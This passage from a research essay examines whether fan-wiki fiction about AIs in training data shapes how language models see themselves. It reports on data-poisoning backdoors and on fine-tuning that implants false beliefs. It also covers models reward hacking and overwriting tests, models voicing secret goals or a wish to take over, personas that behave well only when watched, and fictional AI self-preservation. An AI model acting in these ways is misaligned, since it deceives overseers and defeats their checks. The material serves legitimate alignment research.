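None of these choices are public for the best-known commercial models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) traces how little OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI declined to describe the dataset in its technical report on GPT-4. When it released the parameters of two models called GPT-OSS in 2025, it described the training data only as trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Most commercial models have still very likely been trained on some fan-wiki text, because Fandom is so prominent in the crawl and because open datasets with different methods retain material of this kind. This is an inference, and it gives no figure for any particular model.

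### The dose

A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a recent model, and includes the whole of Fanatic Fandom once. The wikis' share is

7.43 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.05%.

A separate estimate based on Common Crawl page counts is similar. Fandom has 0.067% of the pages in Common Crawl, so it would supply about 10 billion of the 15 trillion tokens if its pages were of average length and survived filtering at the average rate.

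Only a small part of this text is about artificial minds. If the proportion is 1%, which is a guess, the model is trained on about 74 million tokens on the subject, or five in every million training tokens. At 0.1% the total would be 7 million, and at 5% it would be 370 million. Reading a few hundred random pages from Fanatic Fandom, which is free to download, would give a better estimate of the proportion.

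| Training set | Wiki text the model reads | About AI minds, if 1% | Share of all training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens, Fandom included once | 7.4 billion tokens | 74 million | 0.0005% |
| 15 trillion tokens, Fandom repeated four times | 29.7 billion tokens | 297 million | 0.002% |
| Comma, 1 trillion tokens | 13.7 billion tokens | 137 million | 0.014% |

The last row applies the 1% guess to a collection that includes many non-fiction wikis, so its estimate is probably too high. Even so, wiki text may make up a much larger share of a small open model's training data than of a large commercial model's.

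At about three-quarters of a word per token, 74 million tokens is about 55 million words, the length of about 550 novels. But the same model is also trained on novels, film reviews, news reports and research papers about AI. The entertainment, literature and games text in DCLM alone is more than a trillion tokens, and all of Fanatic Fandom would be 0.7% of that. If fiction shapes what models learn about AIs, most of the fiction in their training data comes from outside Fandom.

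### Why share is a poor guide to influence

An experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a training set, shows why text could matter even if it makes up only five in a million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes from scratch and hid a small number of poisoned documents among the ordinary text. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, a rare trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not reliably enough.

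For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The 74 million tokens in the calculation above make up a larger share and are well over a hundred times as much text. On those numbers alone, there would easily be enough wiki fiction to influence a model.

The comparison is misleading, however, because the trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, where gibberish always followed it. Every example pushed the model's parameters the same way, and no amount of clean text on other subjects pushed them back. The word "AI", by contrast, appears in an enormous number of documents that portray AIs in conflicting ways, so the wikis' share of those documents matters. If wikis supply one in a thousand of the sentences that begin "The AI wanted to", a model that predicts well should give their typical endings about a thousandth of the weight. Portrayals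 also vary among the wikis, as GAIA and SCP-079 show.

The result may apply better to text that looks like a wiki. Few documents outside the SCP Wiki and its imitators open the way its reports do, so this opening could work like a trigger. A few hundred reports might be enough to teach a model how a captive computer behaves in text that opens this way, regardless of its other training data. It is much less clear whether this would affect its answer to a plain question such as "What are you?", which looks nothing like an SCP report. Souly and colleagues tested neither case. They measured a narrow, easily recognised behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. A diffuse change in what a model predicts about AIs would be harder to detect.

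These counts make it likely that many models are trained on wiki fiction, but they cannot show whether it affects them. The amounts are large enough that an effect should not be dismissed, but too small to assume one.

### Machine-written text on the wikis

People now also use chatbots to write wiki pages. A crawler can then collect those pages for the next round of training, so a model may learn about AIs from stories that an earlier model wrote.

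The SCP Wiki's volunteers try to prevent this. The site bans text and images from generative AI, and applicants must type out a promise to "refrain from posting any AI-generated or AI-assisted content". The volunteers log suspected cases on a separate staff site. In one case, staff found that the membership application itself was machine-written. The applicant also had two drafts from October 2025 that seemed to be slightly different outputs for the same idea.

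Another SCP Wiki record concerns a new member's draft about an uncontainable being called Alex who beats other monsters at chess. The first version contained what looked like a chatbot's advice to the writer, suggesting a different object class "if you want him to at least be 'resisted' in-universe". The writer later deleted it, but staff had kept a copy. If a chatbot did write the draft, it could reproduce the site's format, including the object classes and the dry tone. That is only modest evidence that its training data included SCP reports, because the member may have pasted an example into the prompt.

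Under the SCP Wiki's earlier policy, writers who used AI lost their membership for a first offence and were permanently banned for a second. Staff have since proposed a permanent ban for the first offence, along with the power to delete machine-written pages without the usual process. They argue that first-offence warnings achieved little, because almost nobody who received one went on to write a successful article honestly. Most either used AI again or abandoned their accounts. The proposal would also ban machine translation, on the grounds that translating fiction is creative work.

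None of these rules restrict writing about AI. An earlier SCP Wiki proposal to ban generated text explicitly allowed "Writing about AIs". It also allowed contributions from an artificial general intelligence, provided it met the site's age limit.

The ban should keep most machine-written text off the main site, but it is less effective against drafts. The SCP Sandbox is a public website, and staff recommended action against the member who drafted the chess-playing monster only if that person tried to publish the page or asked for feedback on it. Meanwhile, a crawler could have copied the draft, including the chatbot's advice.

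## Theories of how a model forms a view of itself

Training a model on millions of words about imaginary AIs would have little effect on an assistant if the model never applied those words to itself. Whether it does depends on where the assistant's character comes from. Researchers and bloggers have proposed several accounts, most of which treat the assistant as a character that a language model plays. They disagree about what shapes that character, and so about how much a fan wiki could contribute to it.

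### Simulators and role-play

In the 2010s, early writers on AI safety compared a few imagined designs. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* describes three: an agent that would pursue a goal without further instructions, a genie that would carry out orders, and an oracle that would answer questions. In September 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was none of these.

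In an essay, janus compares a trained model to the laws of physics, which govern people without sharing their ambitions. janus calls the model a simulator, a general rule for continuing text, and calls the characters in that text simulacra. The same model can write a smuggler's plan and a border guard's. In janus's words, a model trained for prediction "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives". The prompt largely determines which agent appears.

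Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The simplest chatbot is a base model with a hidden script in front of the user's message. The script introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues the script in whatever way its training text makes likely.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the result with the game of 20 questions. Asked to think of an object, a chatbot does not settle on one. It produces answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object. They think character works in the same way. Many possible characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. In symbols, with c standing for a character,

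p(next words | conversation) = Σ p(c | conversation) × p(next words | c, conversation),

where the sum runs over all the characters the model could play. This formula is only a way of describing the output, as Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model explicitly represents any characters inside.

Fiction can affect both factors in the sum. More stories about captive computers could make such a character more probable, and their details could change how it talks. Shanahan and colleagues expected something like this, writing that a suitable prompt will lead a chatbot to play a familiar science-fiction character, the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself.

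On this account, wiki text should matter mostly when a conversation resembles it. A prompt laid out like an SCP report should lead the model to play a prisoner who wants to escape, while a question about spreadsheets should not. In a long conversation about captivity, the model could gradually come to sound like SCP-079, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. The effect should also be larger in base models, the main subject of Shanahan and colleagues' paper, than in finished assistants.

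A model that is role-playing can still cause harm. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) dismisses a chatbot's professed wish for self-preservation as "mere" role play, because the chatbot has no self worth preserving. But it also points out that when an assistant can make purchases and use other tools, role-playing an action differs little from taking it. For example, if a model connected to an email account plays Lore, Data's treacherous brother in *Star Trek*, the emails it sends are real.

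### The assistant as an unfinished character

When developers first asked language models to play a helpful AI assistant, hardly any text by or about such assistants existed for the models to imitate. The blog essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) focuses on this gap. Developers described the assistant with a few adjectives, chiefly "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", which could fit many different characters. They do not settle whether the assistant is lonely or how it feels about its successor, yet the model has to produce some answer when a user asks.

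In the discussion that followed *the void*, nostalgebraist suggested that most of an assistant's noticeable traits came either from people's early, perhaps thoughtless, choices or from models filling in what nobody had specified. Even having the assistant think of itself as an AI was a choice, though nostalgebraist considers it the right one for the sake of honesty.

If this is correct, wiki text should have the most influence on questions that the developer left open. If a company describes in detail how its assistant regards being shut down, SCP-079 should have less influence on the assistant's view of shutdown. The influence of wiki text should also have shrunk since 2022, because the web now contains a great deal of writing about real assistants, and companies publish long specifications of how theirs should behave. Chris Leong made this second point in a comment on the essay, saying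 that there is "less of a void these days".

The essay also criticizes people for imagining AI disasters in great detail while treating AI virtues as an afterthought. Orion's Arm is an exception, with thousands of words on how benevolent AIs might run a society, though without anyone's consent.

### Picking a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, turned these ideas into a more definite claim about training. It holds that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AIs. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

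Some of the evidence comes from models that talk as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why any developer would train an assistant to say these things, but a model whose assistant character is based partly on human characters might well say them.

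Marks and colleagues also expect fictional AIs to shape a model's view of itself. The model learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI, so it will probably draw on what it has learned about how AIs behave. They name the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models. They also list traits that would suit an assistant but seldom appear in fiction, such as comfort with being turned off and with having no lasting memory.

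The wikis do little to fill that gap. They have plenty about memory loss, but in the *Star Wars* entries, owners erase droids' memories to stop them developing personalities. A model that learned about forgetting from Wookieepedia would learn about it as a form of control. If persona selection is right, adding such pages to the training data could make a resentful assistant slightly more likely, even though the droids are friendly.

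The human characters on these wikis may shape a model's view of itself more than any of the robots do. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who studied the internal activity of several models and found a direction that seems to track how assistant-like a character is. The assistant sits at one end, near helpful, professional humans. The same direction already exists in the base models, before they are trained as assistants. An assistant that resembles a good consultant may therefore draw less on fictional robots.

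### Predictions that come true

In 2025, the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a narrower hypothesis, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment. If a model's training data contains a lot of text predicting that powerful AIs will have bad goals, the model may become more likely to adopt bad goals. The text could come from novels, blog posts or safety papers.

Turner hypothesizes that each time a model is trained on a sentence in which an AI deceives someone, its parameters shift slightly towards predicting deceit from AIs. This concern is different from the worry that a model will find out what people fear about AI, which a capable model could work out even if a developer removed every document about those fears.

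On this theory, the moral character of the AIs described in the wikis matters. Pages about rampancy should make misbehaviour more likely, and pages about Star Trek's Data should make it less likely. General statements about AIs should also have more effect than biographies of individual AIs. As Marks and colleagues note, Tice and colleagues have since found that changing the amount of training text about good and bad AIs shifts a model's behaviour in the expected direction, though their study did not test wikis.

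Self-preservation is a poor test of the hypothesis, however, because it is not specific to AIs. Almost every human story contains a character who wants to live. If a developer deleted HAL, SCP-079 and every other fictional machine from a training set, the model would still learn that characters facing destruction usually try to avoid it.

### Why HAL and not a help page?

These theories assume that a model told "you are an AI made by a company" will draw on stories about AIs. It could instead draw on the huge amount of dull text about real ones, such as help pages for Amazon's Alexa, product reviews and papers on chatbots. An assistant that answers customer queries matches that description much more closely than an archailect, which is made of planet-sized computers.

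For ordinary requests, everyday text about machines probably shapes a model's view of itself more than worldbuilding fiction does. Marks and colleagues report that the internal activity patterns representing chatbots such as Alexa and computer-controlled video game characters are commonly active while an assistant talks to a user. So the label "AI" does bring in associations with other machines, including mundane ones.

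Help pages have little to offer when the situation becomes strange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a model's training text about AI systems is documentation and 5% is fiction, but that the fiction describes an AI learning of its own replacement 100 times as often per page. Fiction then supplies

(5 × 100) ÷ (5 × 100 + 95 × 1) ≈ 84%

of the examples of that situation. A model could therefore behave like a help page all day and like a character in a story on the one occasion when an email mentions its successor.

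Marks and colleagues describe a test that fits this pattern. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have given Claude this goal. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI risk. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, but manuals for chatbots do not describe such goals, so the model drew this one from elsewhere.

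The test shows that a model can draw on AI discourse when it plays an AI, but not that it drew on fan fiction, since the paperclip example became famous through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The test also covers only what a model writes after a leading prompt. Marks and colleagues provide slightly better evidence when they report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips.

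If resemblance decides which stories a model uses, the archailects are probably the least influential AIs in the wikis. SCP-079's situation is much more like a chatbot's. It answers questions from staff, forgets most of what happened before yesterday and belongs to an organisation that could destroy it. The "smart" AIs of *Halo* also resemble chatbots, because they are helpful assistants with a limited working life.

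Language models resemble real chatbots more closely than they resemble fictional AIs. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, janus argued that traces of earlier language models in training data influence later models more than any particular discussion does. One example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023, when it threatened some users and told others it loved them. By this reasoning, a thousand news stories about Sydney could influence a later model more than the whole SCP Wiki does. If developers simply punished every mention of Sydney, janus warned, later models might learn to hide their resemblance to it.

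### The case that post-training settles the matter

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of *the void* but thought it overstated the effect of writing about misaligned AI. He argued that such writing does change a base model's predictions, but that post-training has a much stronger effect that outweighs the change.

He offered a toy model with two possible personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment in the training data might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds, but post-training shifts it by far more. If the two start out equally likely and post-training contributes 20 bits in favour of the good one, the odds of getting the bad persona are about one in a million. If unpleasant stories add two bits the other way, the odds quadruple to about four in a million, an increase that hardly matters.

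In the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, a commenter replying to Hubinger pointed out that many different characters would behave well throughout post-training, including some that only pretend to be good. Training cannot favour one character over another if both give the same answers. In that case, post-training contributes zero bits in the toy model, and the two bits from the stories raise the chance of the bad persona from 50% to 80%.

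The disagreement depends on how often a sincere assistant and a pretender would respond differently in training. They would differ constantly in rudeness or bad arithmetic, and Hubinger is surely right about those cases. But developers may have almost no examples that distinguish the two in how they would act if they were certain nobody was watching, so what the model absorbed from old stories could still affect its behavior there.

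In the same discussion of *the void*, Vivek Hebbar and Jan Kulveit doubted this reasoning. Hebbar expected real training to be far from such a tidy weighing of evidence and thought Hubinger's point might halve the worry at best. He suggested measuring how well early biases survive later training. Kulveit guessed that heavy pressure in post-training could entrench something unpleasant, such as a persona that lives under constant surveillance and is fluent in doublethink. The SCP Foundation's conscripted AIs would be a fair model for that persona.

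Sam Marks was also sceptical in 2025. He argued that developers will sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, such as when a model passes a programming test by hard-coding the answers, and that this would undo the benefit of training it on hopeful text. Developers also cannot stop users from typing things that cast humans as the enemy. By February 2026, he and his co-authors were recommending stories about admirable AIs as training data. The two positions are compatible, since such training can be worth doing without being the main safeguard, but the emphasis has clearly changed.

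Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that suggests post-training does more than pick a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly even chances. The assistant's preferences had apparently spread into the user's text, which would be unexpected under a simple simulator account.

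Developers can also describe the assistant directly in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. This can easily establish the assistant's name and maker, but it is less reliable for deeper traits because, as Shanahan and colleagues observe, a long conversation can extend or overwrite the prompt's brief description.

Commercial and practical pressures also shape how an assistant describes itself. Companies want one recognisable character because customers find it easy to talk to, and regulators want something they can hold to account. Splitting a job among many copies of a model gets more done, which favours assistants that can treat the copies as part of a team. Self-descriptions that users enjoy and repost end up in more training data. An assistant that presents itself as one continuous being will keep meeting evidence that it isn't,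 such as when a user mentions yesterday's conversation and it has no record of it. As models learn more about how they work, borrowed ideas about themselves that conflict with the facts should become less common.

The technical facts about an assistant are compatible with more than one view of what it is. It could identify with its parameters, in which case replacement looks like death, or with a character that continues from one version to the next, in which case replacement is more like growing older. Most of the AIs in the wiki sample have a single body or machine and something to lose, so fiction could still tip a model towards the first view even if it knew every technical detail of its own construction.

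### What would count against each account

| Account | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Simulators and role-play | A model pursues the same goals in every kind of text, whatever character the prompt calls for |
| The unfinished character | New text about AIs changes traits that developers specified in detail as much as traits they left open |
| Persona selection | Assistants keep behaving in ways that no person or character in the training data would |
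| Self-fulfilling misalignment | Large changes in the amount of text about bad AIs make no difference to how a model behaves |
| Post-training settles the matter | Models that differ only in their pretraining text still behave differently after thorough post-training |

Persona selection is the hardest of these theories to refute. Marks and colleagues accept that very unhuman behaviour would be evidence against it, but when a model keeps answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they attribute this to the limited abilities of the underlying model, which is like an author who cannot write the character any better. They may well be right, but the same explanation could be given for a lot of odd behaviour that has not yet been observed.

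A negative result from an experiment on wiki text alone would not refute any of the accounts either, because none of them implies that five tokens in a million are enough to change an assistant.

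## Fine-tuning experiments: from written descriptions to behaviour

Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, so researchers often use it to test whether a model applies what it has learned about AIs to itself. The model has to act on written descriptions of an AI from its training without seeing them again in the prompt.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this ability out-of-context reasoning. They explain why knowing the facts is not enough with a story about the actor Brad Pitt, who wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know everything on Orion's Arm about AIs without using any of it to decide how an AI assistant should answer.

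### Seven chatbots that did not exist

Berglund and colleagues wrote descriptions of seven imaginary chatbots. Pangolin answers in German. Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. Albatross gives wrong answers, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, on these descriptions, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then prompted the model with a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

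The first attempt failed. The model fine-tuned on 300 identical copies of each description answered correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a model with no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the automatic marking.

They then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times, producing lines such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. Replacing a tenth of the identical copies with paraphrases was enough to beat the untrained model. Examples of other chatbots at work made no difference unless the training set also contained paraphrases.

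One likely reason is that a model can memorise a repeated sentence word for word, whereas 300 different sentences share only their meaning. This makes the reworded repetition on Orion's Arm more important than it looks, because Berglund and colleagues had to create that kind of repetition deliberately.

At 17% accuracy, the model still usually failed. The models were much better at recalling a description than at acting on it, and even the smallest learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly. Larger models were better at acting on them. GPT-3 is now very old, so newer models would probably do better on the same test.

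A harder version of the prompt asked how "Latent's AI assistant" would reply, without naming the chatbot. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents: that a company called Latent made Pangolin, and that Pangolin speaks German. The best model scored 9%. This version is closer to the situation with wikis, because users rarely tell an assistant that it is SCP-079. The model would have to connect "I am an AI made by a company" with something it had learned about AIs in stories, and then act on it.

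The order of name and description in the training text also matters. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not produce Smith's name when asked who was mayor. Most wiki entries also give a name before a description. An assistant's situation matches the description (a computer that answers questions for an organisation) but does not include the name, so the model may not connect the two. That would be another reason to expect general statements about AIs to have more effect than biographies, but none of these experiments tested it.

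Berglund and colleagues also tested the effect of further training. They took a smaller model that had learned about the seven chatbots and rewarded it for writing positive film reviews, with an undisclosed reward about ten times as large for writing in German. After 500 steps the model was answering in German 88% of the time. A second model, trained on the same documents minus those about Pangolin, never learned to do this. So later training does not always erase what a model has learned from descriptions. If it rewards the behaviour described, the descriptions can help the model find that behaviour.

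### Do models discount unreliable sources?

A model that predicts text well should learn which sources agree with the rest of its training data. If it treats fan fiction as a poor guide to real AIs, the wikis might do little harm.

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, further training text matched one outlet or the other. They then asked the model about the remaining 20. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had always been right, 92% when it had been right three-quarters of the time, and 60% when the outlets were equally reliable. The test only covered recalling the descriptions. Early tests of whether a model would act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions were inconclusive.

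Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's past accuracy changes how much a model learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings such as "xyz", then wrote definitions linking each string to a person. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag were always right, and those with the second were always wrong. When a correct definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, for example, other training text described xyz as a queen.

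After this training, the researchers gave the model new definitions with the same two tags, but no other text from which it could tell which were right. The model later answered questions better about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. In the first stage, the model had also learned some of the unreliable definitions, even though this made its training questions slightly harder to answer.

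Meaningless tags are very different from a notice that says "this is fiction". In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used ordinary words instead, linking some strings to a person with "is" and others with "is not". Direct questions about whom a string stood for showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better, but "is" had no advantage over "is not" when the questions were about details such as the person's country. A plain denial can change a model's direct answer while leaving looser associations in place, and a fiction notice might have the same weakness.

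The researchers also examined the model's internal activity while it answered questions. With the usual word order, they could not tell from this activity which tag a definition had carried. The model had apparently learned more from one source than the other without keeping a usable record of the source. The researchers could recover the tag when they moved it to after the string it defined, so whether the model keeps such a record may depend heavily on how a page is laid out.

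Pretraining may not teach a model to distrust wikis. An article on Memory Alpha helps the model predict other text about Star Trek, so the model should learn when to use the article rather than ignore it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a document's apparent authority hardly affects whether a model accepts its claims. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In one test they rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. The model accepted the claim to about the same extent each time. This result only shows that famous names are not necessary, because believable invented professors are much less obviously fictional than a galactic empire.

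### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model might repeat a claim from its training documents without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the model applied the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements. They call the combined result "belief depth".

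The researchers chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to absurd physics. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, 100 degrees hotter than usual. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned an assistant made by Meta on the mixture. They then gave the assistant tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

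The fine-tuned models generally used the false claims in these tasks. They also kept to most of the claims when the researchers warned them that they had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the claims for four turns. A model that had only been told to pretend a claim was true answered ordinary questions in much the same way, but did badly once it was told to examine its own reasoning. Fine-tuning had evidently done more than get the models to pretend.

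Fine-tuning implanted the most absurd claims less firmly. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Fine-tuning generally worked better for claims to which the original model had assigned a higher probability.

The statements about AI on worldbuilding wikis vary in the same way. A model has plenty of evidence that droids in a distant galaxy don't exist, but much less against the idea that a machine can develop a personality through experience, or that an advanced AI will resent its makers. If the pattern Slocum and colleagues found holds for wikis, models should most easily absorb the general claims about machine minds as fact, because those claims are the least obviously fictional.

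Familiar fiction may be easier for a model to keep separate from fact. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models by placing 100 statements in a prompt and then asking about real facts. Some prompts contained familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home. Others contained made-up names that the models could not have encountered before. The unfamiliar names generally led models to abandon more of the true statements they had accepted earlier, and some models abandoned more than half.

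One possible explanation is that a model recognises Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and so changes little else. If so, it should isolate Star Trek better than Orion's Arm, which is much less famous. But Dies and colleagues changed only the prompts and the labels they used to read the models' internal activity. They did not train the models on any fiction, so their result is weak evidence about what training does.

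A belief that looks firm when a model is asked about it directly may still have little effect on the model's decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the true versions. In direct comparisons of the two answers, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

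The researchers then tested the same knowledge in a guessing game. The board shows eight cities, and a simple program must pick the capital of a given country. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four particular cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. Exactly four of these questions separate the true capital from the false one. For the program to pick Berlin, the model has to give the answer that fits Berlin on at least three of those four, or on two if the tie-break favours Berlin.

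The false training raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In the most recent Qwen model tested, the rate rose from 0.3% to 2.7%, even though the model preferred the false capital 99.6% of the time when asked directly. The training also caused other mistakes. One Google model's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10 points. The remaining errors were other cities, which can happen when some of a model's answers fit the truth and others fit the falsehood.

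Similarly, a model could describe AIs in the language of a fan wiki but rarely act on that description. Some models did the opposite, still preferring the true capital in direct questions but picking the false one more often in the game.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained one set of models on the posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text, then prompted them for summaries and briefings about the fires. The arson-arrest claim appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 from those trained on the corrected posts and 1 from those trained on neutral text. Most of the prompts behind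 those 15 answers did not mention arson.

Models often repeated the story without the number. Similarly, a model trained on wiki fiction might forget that SCP-079 ran on a 1978 computer, or that it came from the SCP Wiki, and still associate captive AIs with escape. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this, and their posts, unlike a horror story, made a factual claim about real events.

### When the documents are about AI assistants

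Post-training gives a model many examples of good behaviour, so any description of bad behaviour has to compete with them. Meinke and Evans (2023) created a small version of this conflict in *Tell, don't show* by training a Llama 2 chatbot on conversations in which an assistant helped with broken objects but always refused to give medical advice. The same training set included written statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts that never came up in the conversations.

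Refusals began with "Sorry" and helpful answers with "Sure", so the researchers compared the probabilities of those two words. For the body parts in the statements, they measured

log(p(Sure) ÷ p(Sorry)) with the statements − log(p(Sure) ÷ p(Sorry)) without them.

The average over 20 repetitions was 0.58, which multiplies the odds of a helpful answer by about 1.8. That would raise a 1% chance to slightly less than 2%, although Meinke and Evans give the equivalent as 3%. The effect was systematic but much too small to overcome the examples. In a related task, the effect grew surprisingly little from a model with 330 million parameters to one with 175 billion.

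This supports Evan Hubinger's view that post-training outweighs stories about AI, at least where the training examples are close to the situation the model faces. Here they were very close, because advice about an ear is much like advice about a hip. Post-training is unlikely to include such close examples of everything an assistant might face.

Hubinger later helped to supervise a more realistic test at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For instance, a model graded on whether its program passes a test might rewrite the test. They present the work as preliminary.

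The researchers used an AI model to write two sets of documents about Claude. The first set describes Claude as always cheating when it can, and the second describes it as following the user's intentions and never cheating. Both sets discuss cheating at length and use similar vocabulary, but neither contains an example of it. This let the researchers separate the effect of the claims about Claude from the effect of training on text about cheating. They trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a favourable review of a phone from its specifications.

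| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, base version | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are the share of responses that a classifier judged to be cheating. The pattern did not hold in every model. The "cheats" documents did not raise the rate in one of the other models, and the "never cheats" documents did not lower it in another. Some tasks also had blurred boundaries, so even an honest model could be marked down for pretentious writing.

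The documents also affected the models' reasoning. In the largest model, the share of responses with private reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the "cheats" documents. It rose to 2.2% after training on the "never cheats" documents, probably because some of those described following the user's wishes as the best way to earn reward. Training on text about a well-behaved AI can apparently give a model a way of thinking that the text's writers did not intend.

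Hu and colleagues next gave the Haiku models different kinds of post-training. The effects were clear after minimal training that rewarded only the correct answer format, although the worst behaviour remained very rare. The model trained on the "cheats" documents tried to overwrite a programming test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

More realistic post-training reduced such attempts to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one method. Subtler effects sometimes remained. Models trained on the "cheats" documents still cheated slightly more under every method, although some of the differences may have been due to chance. Training on sample conversations removed more of the effect than reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. Hu and colleagues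 expect the usual combination of the two to remove even more.

Another experiment supports the commenter who told Hubinger that good behaviour in training can hide different characters. Hu and colleagues trained the models on sample conversations until all of them showed little reasoning about reward, then trained them in a new environment that rewarded cheating. All the models began to cheat more, but those trained earlier on the "cheats" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

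### Traits that come as a set

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a fictional character could influence an assistant even if nobody trains the assistant to imitate that character. The experiment used three invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

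For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on a mix of these documents and ordinary web text. The documents alone had no visible effect on the second trait. For instance, neither model expressed a wish to conquer humanity in any test answer.

The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the first trait, such as an interest in quantum mechanics. The second trait now appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. After this training on quantum physics alone, one model's answers began to include the goal of subjugating humanity. The same questions and answers had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the documents.

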